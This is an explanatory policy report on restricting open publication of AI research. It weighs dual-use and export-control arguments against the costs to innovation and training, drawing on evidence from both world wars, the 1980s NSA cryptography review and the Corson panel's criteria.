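# Restricting Open Publication of AI Research: Costs, Security Arguments and Middle-Power Coordination

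## What restricting publication means, and who decides

Open publication of research means making a paper, its code, its data or a trained model available to anyone, without vetting the reader. This is normal in artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers post papers online, often with the software behind them. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, describes the open sharing of such software as routine and expected. A publication restriction is any rule or practice that withholds research, delays it, redacts it or limits its audience. These range from government restrictions backed by prison sentences to an author waiting a few weeks to publish.

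The case for restriction starts from dual-use research, which serves both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a program that finds flaws in software helps both people who repair the software and people who want to break into it. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) called the wider problem an information hazard, which he defined as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Because the information is true, censors cannot defend restricting it by claiming that readers lose nothing.

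### What can be withheld

A research project produces several things that researchers can publish or withhold separately. The smallest is the fact that something is possible, which fits in a sentence, takes no skill to pass on and can't be taken back. A laboratory that announces a result but withholds the paper still reveals to rivals that the problem has a solution and that the search is worth funding. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's taxonomy, lists a related danger called the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a potent idea can raise the risk even when people already know the idea.

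An idea, meaning a general approach, spreads almost as easily, through conversation and people changing jobs. It is also especially prone to independent rediscovery, in which others find a withheld result by themselves. A method adds the steps and settings that make the idea work, and a reader needs skill and equipment to use it. In AI the equipment can be modest. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Other methods show their benefits only in very large training runs, so they are less useful to a reader without a data centre, even if the paper describes them completely.

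Code and data can be copied perfectly and almost for free. Using working code also takes much less skill than implementing a method from a written description. Some data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be dangerous on its own.

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and modify the model without knowing how it was trained. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) warns that developers who publish their weights, or whose weights leak, cannot shut down the systems that others then build. Many companies instead keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send questions over the internet. This arrangement can still leak a model's capabilities through distillation, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*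 explains as users putting a massive number of questions to a model and training their own model on the answers.

Withholding an AI model mostly delays access to its capabilities, and it delays some people longer than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this by assuming that an actor without access finds an adequate substitute, through theft, independent work or a foreign release, at a constant rate λ per year. After t years, the chance that the actor has a substitute is 1 − e^(−λt), so releasing the AI model at the start adds only e^(−λt) of its usefulness at that date. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for the scattered people who defend computer systems. At one year, release therefore adds about 39 per cent of the AI model's usefulness for the adversaries and about 50 per cent for the defenders. An opportunist with no route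 to a substitute has a rate near zero and gains almost all of it. These rates are assumptions, and Commey's ranking of release policies changes with them.

A group of researchers including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applies a similar test, called marginal risk. According to Princeton Engineering's *For AI, secrecy often doesn't improve security*, they ask how much danger an open model adds beyond that posed by closed models and older tools such as search engines.

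### The range of restrictions

Restrictions run from mild to severe roughly as follows, although a strict employer can bury a paper more thoroughly than a lenient licensing office.

| Restriction | What happens to the work | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary delay | The authors hold it for a time, for instance while others repair a flaw | The authors or their laboratory |
| Redaction | It appears without its most dangerous details | Authors, employers, journals |
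| Company review | An employer checks it and may refuse release | The employer, by contract |
| Funding conditions | A sponsor approves publications or limits who may join the project | A public or private funder, by contract |
| Vetted access | Only people or institutions that have passed a check receive it | The developer, or a government through the terms of a licence |
| Export licence | It may not go abroad without official permission | A national government |
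| Security clearance | Only people whom the state has investigated may see it or work on it | A national government |
| Classification | It becomes an official secret, and disclosure a crime | A national government |

A paper can be redacted and still keep most of its substance. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes graded levels of disclosure. At the most open level, authors release code, data, the evaluation pipeline and aggregate results. At the next level, they redact sensitive prompts, weights or attack details and record their reasons. The precedent is the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and adverse-event data but keep the synthesis route secret.

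Prepublication review, a check by a government, employer or funder before release, can accompany several of these restrictions. It usually rests on a contract the researcher signed in return for a salary, a grant or access to secrets. Some laws also apply to researchers who signed no such contract. Scher points to two American precedents: the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons, and the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. A government may also make a request that the researcher is free to refuse.

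### Export control and its exemption for open research

Export control laws require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Their main purpose is nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading to more states, groups or individuals. Under the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), guidance for research organisations, technical knowledge can be exported through an email, a description over the telephone, or a file that people outside the European Union can open. The list covers only the information peculiarly responsible for reaching a controlled level of performance. For example, one entry concerns converter chips that combine a resolution of at least 16 bits with more than 65 million samples a second, so it does not cover a document explaining how to reach that speed but not that resolution.

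Knowledge can also count as exported without leaving the country. *Deemed exports*, by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs these controls, defines a deemed export as giving a foreigner in the United States access there to source code or technical knowledge on the control list. Access given to naturalised citizens and permanent residents does not count. Britain has no such rule. The UK government's *Export controls applying to academic research* states that a transfer wholly within the country is not an export, whatever the recipient's nationality, though some foreign students need a separate certificate to study sensitive subjects.

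On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the American rule to AI models, ordering Anthropic, an American AI company, to bar foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) noted that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called this the first use of export controls on access to an AI model. Rozenshtein argued that such controls fit weights best, because weights are the technology itself and a customer who sends a question never receives them. The essay in the Harvard Law Review likewise found it a considerable stretch to treat an answer as a "release" of the model. Commerce later eased the order by waiving the licence requirement for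 a list of named entities and their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. This was vetted access, with the government doing the vetting. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, dates the end of the controls to 30 June.

Most export laws exempt research intended for open publication, but the scope of the exemption varies. The American exemption is generous, covering the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines such research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions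 for proprietary or national-security reasons. Intending to publish is enough even if no journal accepts the paper, according to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) lets authors send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers. However, some encryption software remains controlled after publication.

Researchers can lose the exemption without noticing. They keep it if a sponsor only checks a draft for its own confidential information or delays publication briefly to protect a patent. But Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* warns staff that they forfeit it if the sponsor has a right to approve publication or if the team's citizenship is restricted. A company's decision to keep a result proprietary also brings that result under the export rules. An algorithm that a university could publish online without a licence may therefore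 need one if a company keeps it proprietary and sends it abroad.

European law is stricter. It exempts only "basic scientific research" with no primary practical aim, and it treats material as public only once it is already public. Uploading controlled work without permission could therefore break the law. The European Commission gives the example of a researcher who wants to publish an article containing controlled knowledge about signal analysers in an American journal. A general licence covers exports of that knowledge to the United States, but the researcher cannot use it because the article will be readable everywhere. The researcher can cut the controlled passages, limit access to them, or apply for an individual licence. The UK government similarly requires a licence to send controlled work overseas for peer review, but not once the work is published. Australia's rules are closer to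 those of the United States. The simplified test in the Australian Department of Defence's *Fundamental research and nationality Responses to questions* (2025) covers applied as well as basic research, provided that the researchers intend to disclose the results and no other restriction on disclosure applies.

### Three arguments about restriction

Critics say that restriction slows innovation. Outsiders who can read, rerun and modify a result will correct it and find uses that its authors never considered. Without access they can't do that work, and nobody can measure what was lost. Researchers quoted by Princeton Engineering add that closed models leave power with the few companies that control them. E. William Colglazier, a former science adviser to the US secretary of state, argues in *The Precarious Balance Between Research Openness and Security* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023)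 that restriction also harms security, because a country that restricts its basic research learns less from foreign scientists and is more likely to be surprised by discoveries with military uses.

Restricting publication also harms education and training, though more slowly. Students become researchers by working through recent results and publishing their own, and a thesis that nobody outside the laboratory may read does little for its author's career. Controls also affect students in particular. The UK government cautions that academic exemptions are unlikely to cover every part of an MPhil or PhD in controlled technology, because such work is typically applied. Most university research involves no deemed export, according to Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, but foreign students, postdoctoral researchers and visitors may need extra review before they access controlled technology.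 If a field trains fewer people now, it will have fewer experts in ten years, including fewer who would have defended against misuse.

Supporters of restriction respond with a nonproliferation argument. A laboratory can publish withheld research later, but nobody can recall research that has been widely copied, so withholding is the safer mistake. Scher adds that AI progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms, so if a government controlled chips but not research, progress would continue through the other two. Publication may also determine whether amateur attackers gain a capability at all, since they lack a foreign intelligence service's other ways of obtaining it.

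### Why middle powers stand differently

A middle power is a state with real research capacity and diplomatic weight but far less AI capability than the United States or China. Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia and the Netherlands are examples. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) includes South Korea. It cites figures from that country's science ministry showing that in 2025 the United States produced 59 AI models that the research group Epoch AI lists as notable, while China produced 35 and South Korea eight.

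Middle powers contribute widely read research and import the frontier models their companies and universities rely on, but they seldom write the rules for either. When the US Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, users in allied countries lost access to the models along with everybody else. US law also applies to US technology abroad. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's deemed re-export rules, a foreign firm holding controlled US technology must obtain any necessary licence before sharing it with an employee from a third country. A middle power's own rules don't extend abroad in this way. If it tightens them, it hinders its own researchers first, while a laboratory in California or Hangzhou remains free to publish the same result.

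## The cost to innovation and training when research was cut off in two world wars

The best measurements of what researchers lose when they can't see new work come from the two world wars. The First World War cut scientists in the opposing alliances off from much of each other's work for about twelve years. In the Second, the US government put thousands of patent applications under secrecy orders, then lifted most of the orders at once when the fighting ended. Economists have used both episodes to compare people who lost much of their access to new work with similar people who lost little.

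### Science in two camps, 1914 to 1926

German scientists had won more than 40 per cent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before 1914, so Allied scientists had much to lose from being cut off from their work. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured this isolation partly from Harvard librarians' stamps on arriving journals. A German chemistry journal that used to arrive in about 26 days took about 500 in 1917, while the British journal *Nature* took 27 days instead of 10. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and the other Central Powers, and formally ended the boycott only in 1926.

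The cutoff soon changed what scientists cited. In some 35,000 papers from leading journals, the share of references to recent work from the enemy camp fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share for work from the scientists' own country, a drop equal to about 85 per cent of the prewar share. Scientists kept citing enemy papers from before the war at normal rates, which suggests that they had not seen the new ones, rather than that they refused to cite their enemies.

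To estimate how the cutoff affected output, Iaria and colleagues measured how much each field in each country had relied on foreign research before the war. They counted each field's references to frontier research, meaning the top 1 per cent of papers by citations received up to the present, and sorted them into work from home, from friendly countries and from the other camp. American biochemists drew 32 per cent of their frontier references from the other camp, mostly from Germany, while American biologists drew 6 per cent. Both groups were in the same country during the same war, so general disruption does not easily explain why one fell behind the other.

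The estimate comes from a regression on 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914, followed from 1905 to 1930. In simplified form it is:

*papers per year = β₁ × (reliance on the other camp × after 1914) + β₂ × (reliance on friendly countries × after 1914) + scientist effect + year effect + controls*

The scientist effect absorbs lasting differences in ability, and the year effect absorbs whatever affected everyone in a given year. β₁ is the extra change among scientists who had relied on research from the other camp, compared with those who had relied on research from home. The results below are for fields as far apart as American biochemistry and American biology.

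| Outcome after 1914 | Biochemists compared with biologists |
|---|---|
| Papers in leading journals | 0.15 fewer a year, a fall of 33 per cent |
| Papers that led to a Nobel nomination | Yearly chance lower by 0.001, about the whole of the prewar chance |
| New scientific words in paper titles | Lower by 0.07 standard deviations |
| New scientific words that patents later used | Lower by 0.05 standard deviations |

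Iaria and colleagues calculated the patent figure by taking the words each scientist had introduced in paper titles and searching for them in US patents granted 15 to 30 years later, rather than by counting patents. The word "magnetron", which an American physicist introduced in 1923, appears more than 9,500 times in patents, and the device later transformed radar. The fall in the figure therefore means that scientists cut off from foreign work produced fewer ideas that inventors later used.

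Italian physicists, who had relied on the other camp more than almost anyone, published an estimated 55 per cent fewer papers than they would have if they had relied only on research from home. The loss was also concentrated at the very top of the literature, with β₁ at −1.73 when the frontier is defined as the top 1 per cent of research, −0.78 for the top 3 per cent and −0.38 for the top 5 per cent. Scientists with above-median output before the war lost 5 to 15 times as much in absolute terms as the rest, although the less productive half lost more relative to their pre-war output.

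The main result holds when the economists exclude chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas, and when they adjust for each country's war deaths. But it has two weaknesses. Scientists who had relied on friendly foreign countries also lost output, about half as much as those who had relied on the enemy, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Journals, conferences and personal contact also all stopped together, so nobody can say how much of the biochemists' loss came from losing access to papers and how much from losing contact with colleagues.

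### Secret patents in the Second World War

The American secrecy programme is closer to a modern publication restriction, because officials read individual pieces of work and decided which to withhold. Under a law of July 1940, patent examiners passed applications that bore on national defence to technical staff from four agencies. A recommendation from one agency was enough for a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift an order early. Inventors could not appeal, and they risked up to two years in prison if they disclosed an invention. The Patent Office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications. The share reached 71 per cent in cryptography and 61 per cent in radar in the peak year.

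Officials tended to choose the more important inventions for secrecy, and the secret patents eventually drew over one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year. A simple comparison would therefore make secrecy appear to benefit inventions. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, avoided this problem by comparing patents kept secret for different lengths of time. An application from 1940 could spend five years under an order and one from mid-1945 only a few months, because almost all the remaining orders ended on 30 November 1945. For each filing year, Gross measured the citation gap between secret patents and others in the same class, and checked whether the gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. Patents that officials had reviewed but left open served as a check and showed no such pattern.

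Gross found no clear effect across all patents on whether later inventors built on the work, but did find one among firms that had no contract with the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that ran much of the military research. These firms' secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, relative to open patents of the same class and year. The missing citations are mostly from patents filed three or four years after the original, and the difference then fades. Gross interprets this as a lost generation of follow-on inventions, after which inventors caught up.

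Contractors' patents show no detectable loss. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with reliable suppliers, so their case is the closest in this history to a test of vetted access. The test is imperfect because contractors also had the government as a customer.

The evidence on commercial use comes from one company. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 and 1946, but by the 1949 edition there was no significant difference between the two groups. Products based on the secret patents seem to have reached the market late, though other firms may have sold substitutes in the meantime.

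The effect on firms lasted longer. A firm whose wartime patent applications in a field were all secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than a firm with hardly any secret ones, relative to each firm's own record in the early 1930s. In the late 1950s the gap was still about 25 points. Small firms and firms without research contracts account for most of it. Part of the gap may have other causes. A firm with only one or two wartime applications could easily have had all or most of them made secret, and it may have been leaving the field anyway. Some firms may also have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents.

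The secrecy orders apparently kept the technology out of public print. Gross tracked about 1,100 terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war through the full text of later patents and Google Books. Before 1945, terms from secret patents were no more common than other new terms. In 1945 their use jumped, and it stayed high. This evidence can't show whether the orders also kept the technology from the enemy, because espionage would not show up in published text. Gross also excludes the patents of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, because they stayed secret after 1945.

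The United States still issues secrecy orders, though far fewer, with 1,171 among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015. Japan has run a similar system since May 2024 under its Economic Security Promotion Act. Its patent office screens applications in listed technical fields and refers sensitive ones to the Cabinet Office, which can forbid the applicant to disclose the invention or to use it without permission. The Japanese government must compensate applicants for the resulting losses, whereas American inventors during the war could seek payment only for the government's own use of the invention, and only if a patent was eventually granted. Both systems depend on someone applying for a patent, so they would not cover an AI researcher who only posts a paper online.

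### Students and foreign researchers

Neither war study followed students. Iaria and colleagues included only scientists who had a university post by 1914, which kept the sample stable but excluded everyone who trained during the war or the boycott. If those students learned an outdated version of their subject, the estimates leave out that harm.

If AI research were no longer published openly, students would lose the chance to rerun published code and check its results, or to retrain a model and study what happens inside it. A service that only answers questions allows much less, and the company can change or withdraw it halfway through a thesis. Economists have put a figure on the loss for the scientists of 1914 but not on this one. They have measured the movement of students and researchers across borders well, but those measurements don't show the effect of restricting publication.

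Contact with scientists at the frontier matters a great deal to training. Iaria and colleagues conclude that open access to journals would solve only part of the problem, because newcomers struggle to recognise frontier work without guidance from these scientists. They note that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought such contact even more important for someone from a small country.

The most closely studied recent case is the China Initiative, which the US Department of Justice ran from 2018 to 2022 to counter the theft of technology and trade secrets. It did not stop anyone publishing, but investigators targeted individuals, many of them scientists of Chinese origin, and the government brought 77 cases. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) used CVs that researchers had posted online to study the wider rise in tension between the US and China from 2016.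 They compared people with Chinese names to everyone else, before and after 2016, allowing for the country of each person's previous degree.

Students with Chinese names became 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an American university for a doctorate in science or engineering, a fall of about 15 per cent. The fall was 5.7 points among those from the best universities. Graduates with Chinese names from American universities also became about 4 per cent less likely to take their first job in the United States. By a rough calculation, 5,760 Chinese doctoral students went elsewhere between 2016 and 2019. Many of them chose other English-speaking countries, where enrolment of students with Chinese names rose by 2.2 points, or 13 per cent. An American restriction on people can therefore bring talent to Britain, Canada or Australia, but a restriction on papers would not.

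These CVs over-represent people who publish a lot. The decline also began two years before the China Initiative, so the programme cannot be the whole cause. Flynn and colleagues found that it reached people with no professional ties to China, and they cite earlier research that found no rise in visa refusals. They think perceived hostility put students off more than any formal rule did.

Established researchers' output also fell. In the same study, US-based scientists with Chinese names became 8 to 11 per cent less productive and 10 per cent more likely to stop publishing. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) examined a parallel campaign by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, which began asking universities about undisclosed foreign support in 2018. They compared about 35,000 American life scientists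 who had worked with colleagues in China with about 78,000 who had worked only with colleagues from other foreign countries. Relative to the second group, the first group's output of biomedical papers fell by only about 2 per cent, but citations to those papers fell by about 10 per cent. Some of the drop in citations may reflect lost readers in China more than weaker work. In interviews, scientists described losing Chinese students and collaborators and dropping joint projects.

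Evidence from computer science is thinner. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) reports that a majority of Chinese-origin scientists in America felt a chilling effect from the investigations. Engineering and computer science faculty were especially likely to consider avoiding federal grants, and junior faculty were especially likely to consider leaving the country, but these findings don't show how many left. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) counted 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at American universities and found that about half had seven years' experience or less. The paper takes this as a sign that older colleagues had left, but rapid hiring would produce the same pattern.

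Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China cited American research less after 2016, but that those who had relied on it saw little or no fall in their own output. Because American papers stayed public throughout, this result fits the view that researchers can get by without good relations as long as they can read the work. The Allied chemists of 1917 could not do so for a year or more. China's growing research base also gave its scientists more to build on at home, so the comparison with 1917 is only suggestive.

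### How far the findings carry over to AI

AI moves much faster than radar or synthetic rubber did, which changes both the harms and the benefits of secrecy. Secrecy delayed patents on applications from 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years. An AI result withheld that long would miss several generations of models, and might be obsolete before a student or small firm could use it. The secrecy would also protect very little for much of that time. At the rates Commey assumes for withheld AI models, about 91 per cent of sophisticated adversaries and 83 per cent of defenders would have found a substitute within two and a half years. Quick rediscovery would also limit the damage to innovation, though it would help students far less than people with the money and skill to repeat the work.

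Preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review, have removed the delays recorded in Harvard's stamps. A government can no longer restrict access to research by holding up foreign journals in the post. It has to stop the author from publishing, which cuts off friendly readers along with hostile ones. In 1917 an American biologist could still get *Nature* within a month. If an American laboratory withheld a paper today, neither a student in Toronto nor one in Beijing could read it.

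The steep loss at the top of the literature is a problem for narrow restrictions, because a reviewer who blocks only the most powerful AI results would block the work other researchers most need. The economists could identify the top 1 per cent from a century of citations, but a reviewer has to guess before publication and will withhold some harmless work.

Much of the most advanced AI work now happens inside a few companies, which publish less than they used to. A new government restriction would therefore remove less research from circulation than the break of 1914 did. It would probably also hurt those companies least. In the Second World War, large firms and government contractors suffered little measurable harm from secrecy orders, while small firms without contracts stopped patenting in the affected fields. Gross suggests that established firms may even gain when secrecy holds back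 competitors.

If a company withholds a large model's weights, a university that cannot afford the computing to train such a model has no other way to examine one closely. Withholding the training methods does the university little harm in the short term, because it could not afford to use them anyway. For teaching and academic research, restricting weights may well do more harm than restricting many papers, even though weights are also what an attacker can use most directly.

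Middle powers rely on AI research from abroad, which makes them look more like Italian physics than American biology. If a country that produces this research restricted its publication, middle powers could lose more than that country would. The Italian figure of 55 per cent shows how much the size of the loss depends on where a field gets its best ideas, but it is not a forecast for Canadian or Dutch AI because it reflects a break in journals, meetings and personal contact all at once.

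### Whether the security was worth it

Supporters of secrecy can argue that the military benefit justified all these losses. If keeping a radar design out of print for three years saved even one convoy, that would outweigh a few delayed patents and a thinner Du Pont catalogue. Gross does not dispute this and does not try to estimate the military benefit. An estimate would require knowing what Germany and Japan would have built with the information, and how much of it they already had from spies or their own laboratories.

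The reply is weaker for the First World War. Much of the damage came during the boycott that Allied scientists imposed as a punishment after the fighting had ended. The boycott had no security purpose that could justify the damage, and the output of scientists who had relied on research from the other camp had still not recovered by 1930.

Even in the Second World War, the officials who issued secrecy orders did not weigh costs against benefits. One reviewer said he asked whether an invention had a direct bearing on the war effort and whether the information could help the enemy. Neither question concerned what other inventors would lose. Another official admitted to a "natural tendency" to play it safe and leave orders in place. Officials could expect blame if they released the wrong invention, but nobody would blame them for a product that never appeared because an order had lasted too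 long.

Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argued in the editorial *The China Initiative must end* that the programme had found little evidence of illegal activity to justify its expense, and very little evidence that trade secrets had reached China early. Prosecutions are a poor measure of deterrence, however, because deterred thefts never lead to prosecutions. Every estimate of what secrecy achieves has the same problem, and some of the harm is also hard to see, such as doctorates that students never started.

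None of the studies can measure the total loss to a country, because they compare one group of researchers with another and miss any harm that fell equally on both. The technical classes with the most wartime secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. Gross takes this as a hint that the overall damage was limited, but warns that the data are not enough to settle the question. Most of the orders ended within three months of Japan's surrender, and Gross cautions that longer secrecy might have had very different effects. A restriction on AI research would have no comparable end point unless the rule included an expiry date.

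## How the United States chose to leave basic research open in the 1980s

The US government had much weaker powers over civilian research in peacetime than it had used during the war. It discovered how weak those powers were in the late 1970s, when university researchers began to publish work on cryptography, the science of codes. Until then, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had done almost all of the most advanced work in the field. The dispute over publication led first to a trial of voluntary review and then, after a wider inquiry, to a 1985 presidential directive that is still in force.

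### The NSA and the cryptographers

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles behind modern cryptography, including a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over a tapped line. They had used no classified material, but the NSA regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal agency history quoted in Stanford's alumni magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014).

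The National Security Agency (NSA) feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or would notice that their existing codes were weak. American codes were slow to replace. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that some encoding machines then in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030. A published advance could shorten the new equipment's working life.

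In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that papers on cryptography might violate arms export laws. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but told Martin Hellman, a professor there, that the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him if a court found him guilty. Hellman presented his students' papers himself because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. The government took no action.

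The Patent Office also imposed secrecy orders, as it had in wartime, on a cipher device by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin and on a voice scrambler by three engineers in Seattle. It lifted both in 1978 after protests. In May of that year, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the arms export rules were unconstitutional where they required permission to disclose cryptographic ideas developed in the private sector. Their memorandum was not binding, as Pierce (1984) points out in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act but found no support in Congress, so he turned to persuasion.

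### Voluntary review and why it faded

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education convened a study group of nine people in 1980, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the agency needed. In 1981 it recommended a trial of voluntary review instead.

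Under the scheme, authors sent a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency returned it promptly with any request for changes, cuts or a delay, and explained its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the outcome or refuse to take part. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory.

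By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. Pierce considered the scheme a failure that researchers had largely ignored. But the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 reviews suggest that a fair share of authors took part. The NSA complained instead that it received papers at the same time as the journals did, and it feared that a "blockbuster" result would reach print before anyone could stop it.

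Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the review lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) says the review was still in effect, had led to only a few requests for changes, and had done no apparent lasting harm to research. Both accounts could be true if the NSA never formally ended a procedure that most authors had stopped using.

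The scheme placed little burden on researchers, and it is hard to show that it improved security much. Inman later said that less foreign traffic was encrypted than he had feared, because few people outside governments wanted encryption. He also said he would now ask how quickly researchers could supply encryption to protect American companies, and cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet. However, the NSA had other ways to limit strong encryption. In the 1970s it pressed IBM to shorten the key in a proposed national standard from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. The limited spread of encryption therefore doesn't prove that open publication would have been harmless without such measures.

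Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the cryptography review scheme. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and one government agency that understood their papers and used the results. AI researchers now post more papers in a day than those cryptographers published in a year. The scheme is a closer precedent for the NSA's 2026 request to pause AI cryptography research than for a general review of AI papers.

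### What the Corson panel found

By 1982 officials were also restricting research outside cryptography. That August, according to Pierce, three government departments threatened arms export penalties to force more than 100 unclassified papers out of an optical engineering symposium in San Diego. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research, had meanwhile sponsored a study of such controls, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The resulting National Academies report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), examined how far controls on scientific communication would slow the Soviet military and how much they would harm American research, industry and universities.

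The panel accepted that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of Western technology and that a significant part of it had damaged American security. But among the cases of serious loss that officials showed it, the panel found no documented example that resulted directly from open scientific communication. Most of the damage came from legal purchases of equipment, espionage, illegal trade and resale through other countries. The panel concluded that open science posed no material danger in the near term compared with these channels. It did not claim that the Soviet Union learned nothing from journals, and it warned that campuses might become better targets as university research moved closer to products.

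Two of the panel's reasons for this conclusion apply less well today. First, it thought Soviet weapons designers were too conservative, and too isolated from Soviet scientists, to use new research quickly. By contrast, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) describes a Chinese strategy of "military-civil fusion" that directs private commercial activity towards national technological goals.

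Second, the panel distinguished scientific results from know-how, the practical knowledge needed to turn a principle into a working product. It held that know-how is rarely conveyed in writing and that a visitor has to learn it by working with a team for a long time. This described microchip manufacturing well, but AI researchers often publish their know-how as code that outsiders can run the same day, although large training runs still depend on engineers' experience.

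The panel argued for "security by accomplishment". American industry turned new science into products faster than Soviet industry did, so the United States would stay ahead even if both sides read the same journals. Its example was the transistor, because freely publishing research on it in the early 1950s had helped build the American electronics and computer industries. The panel also argued that secrecy rarely lasts, partly because the most important fact about a technology is probably that it exists.

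### The four criteria, applied to an AI paper

The panel recommended no restrictions on university research, basic or applied, unless the technology met all four of the panel's criteria. Monoclonal antibodies and aerodynamics did not meet them, the first because they offered no significant military advantage and the second because the field moved too slowly. The panel thought part of microelectronics might qualify.

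*s1: Simple test-time scaling*, which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford and other American institutions posted in early 2025, is a useful test case. They trained an existing language model on 1,000 worked problems so that it would reason at length before answering. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and they published the model, data and code. The table treats the paper as federally funded university research and puts China in place of the Soviet Union.

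| The panel's criterion | The *s1* paper |
|---|---|
| The technology is advancing quickly, and discoveries soon turn into applications | Met. The authors released a working model with the paper |
| Its military uses are direct and easy to identify, or it is dual-use and concerns how to make something | Met by the second route. The paper gives a recipe for training a general-purpose model |
| Its transfer would give the adversary a significant near-term military advantage | Doubtful. The authors showed gains on mathematics and science questions, and a reviewer would have to guess at the military value |
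| The United States is the only source, or any other possible source is a friendly country with equally secure controls | Not met. The starting model, Qwen2.5, came from the Chinese company Alibaba |

The panel would therefore not have restricted the paper. Much of AI now meets the first two criteria, so in practice a decision would depend on the other two. To apply either one, a reviewer would need to know what foreign laboratories can already do, including work they have not published. In the terms of Commey's model of withheld AI, meeting the fourth criterion means that an adversary's chance of finding a substitute is close to zero.

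A middle power's research would almost never meet the fourth criterion, because a Canadian or Dutch laboratory is rarely the only source of an AI method. The panel, considering this problem for the United States, noted that members of COCOM, the Western allies' committee on exports to the Soviet bloc, enforced their controls very unevenly, and that Sweden and Switzerland were not members.

For research that met all four criteria but did not justify classification, the panel allowed two measures, both by written agreement. The government could bar citizens of named countries from working directly on a project, and it could ask to see manuscripts when researchers submitted them to a journal. It would then have 60 days to request changes, but no power to order them. The panel also wanted the government to keep a regular count of these restrictions so that officials could see their long-term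 effects.

### Classify or leave open

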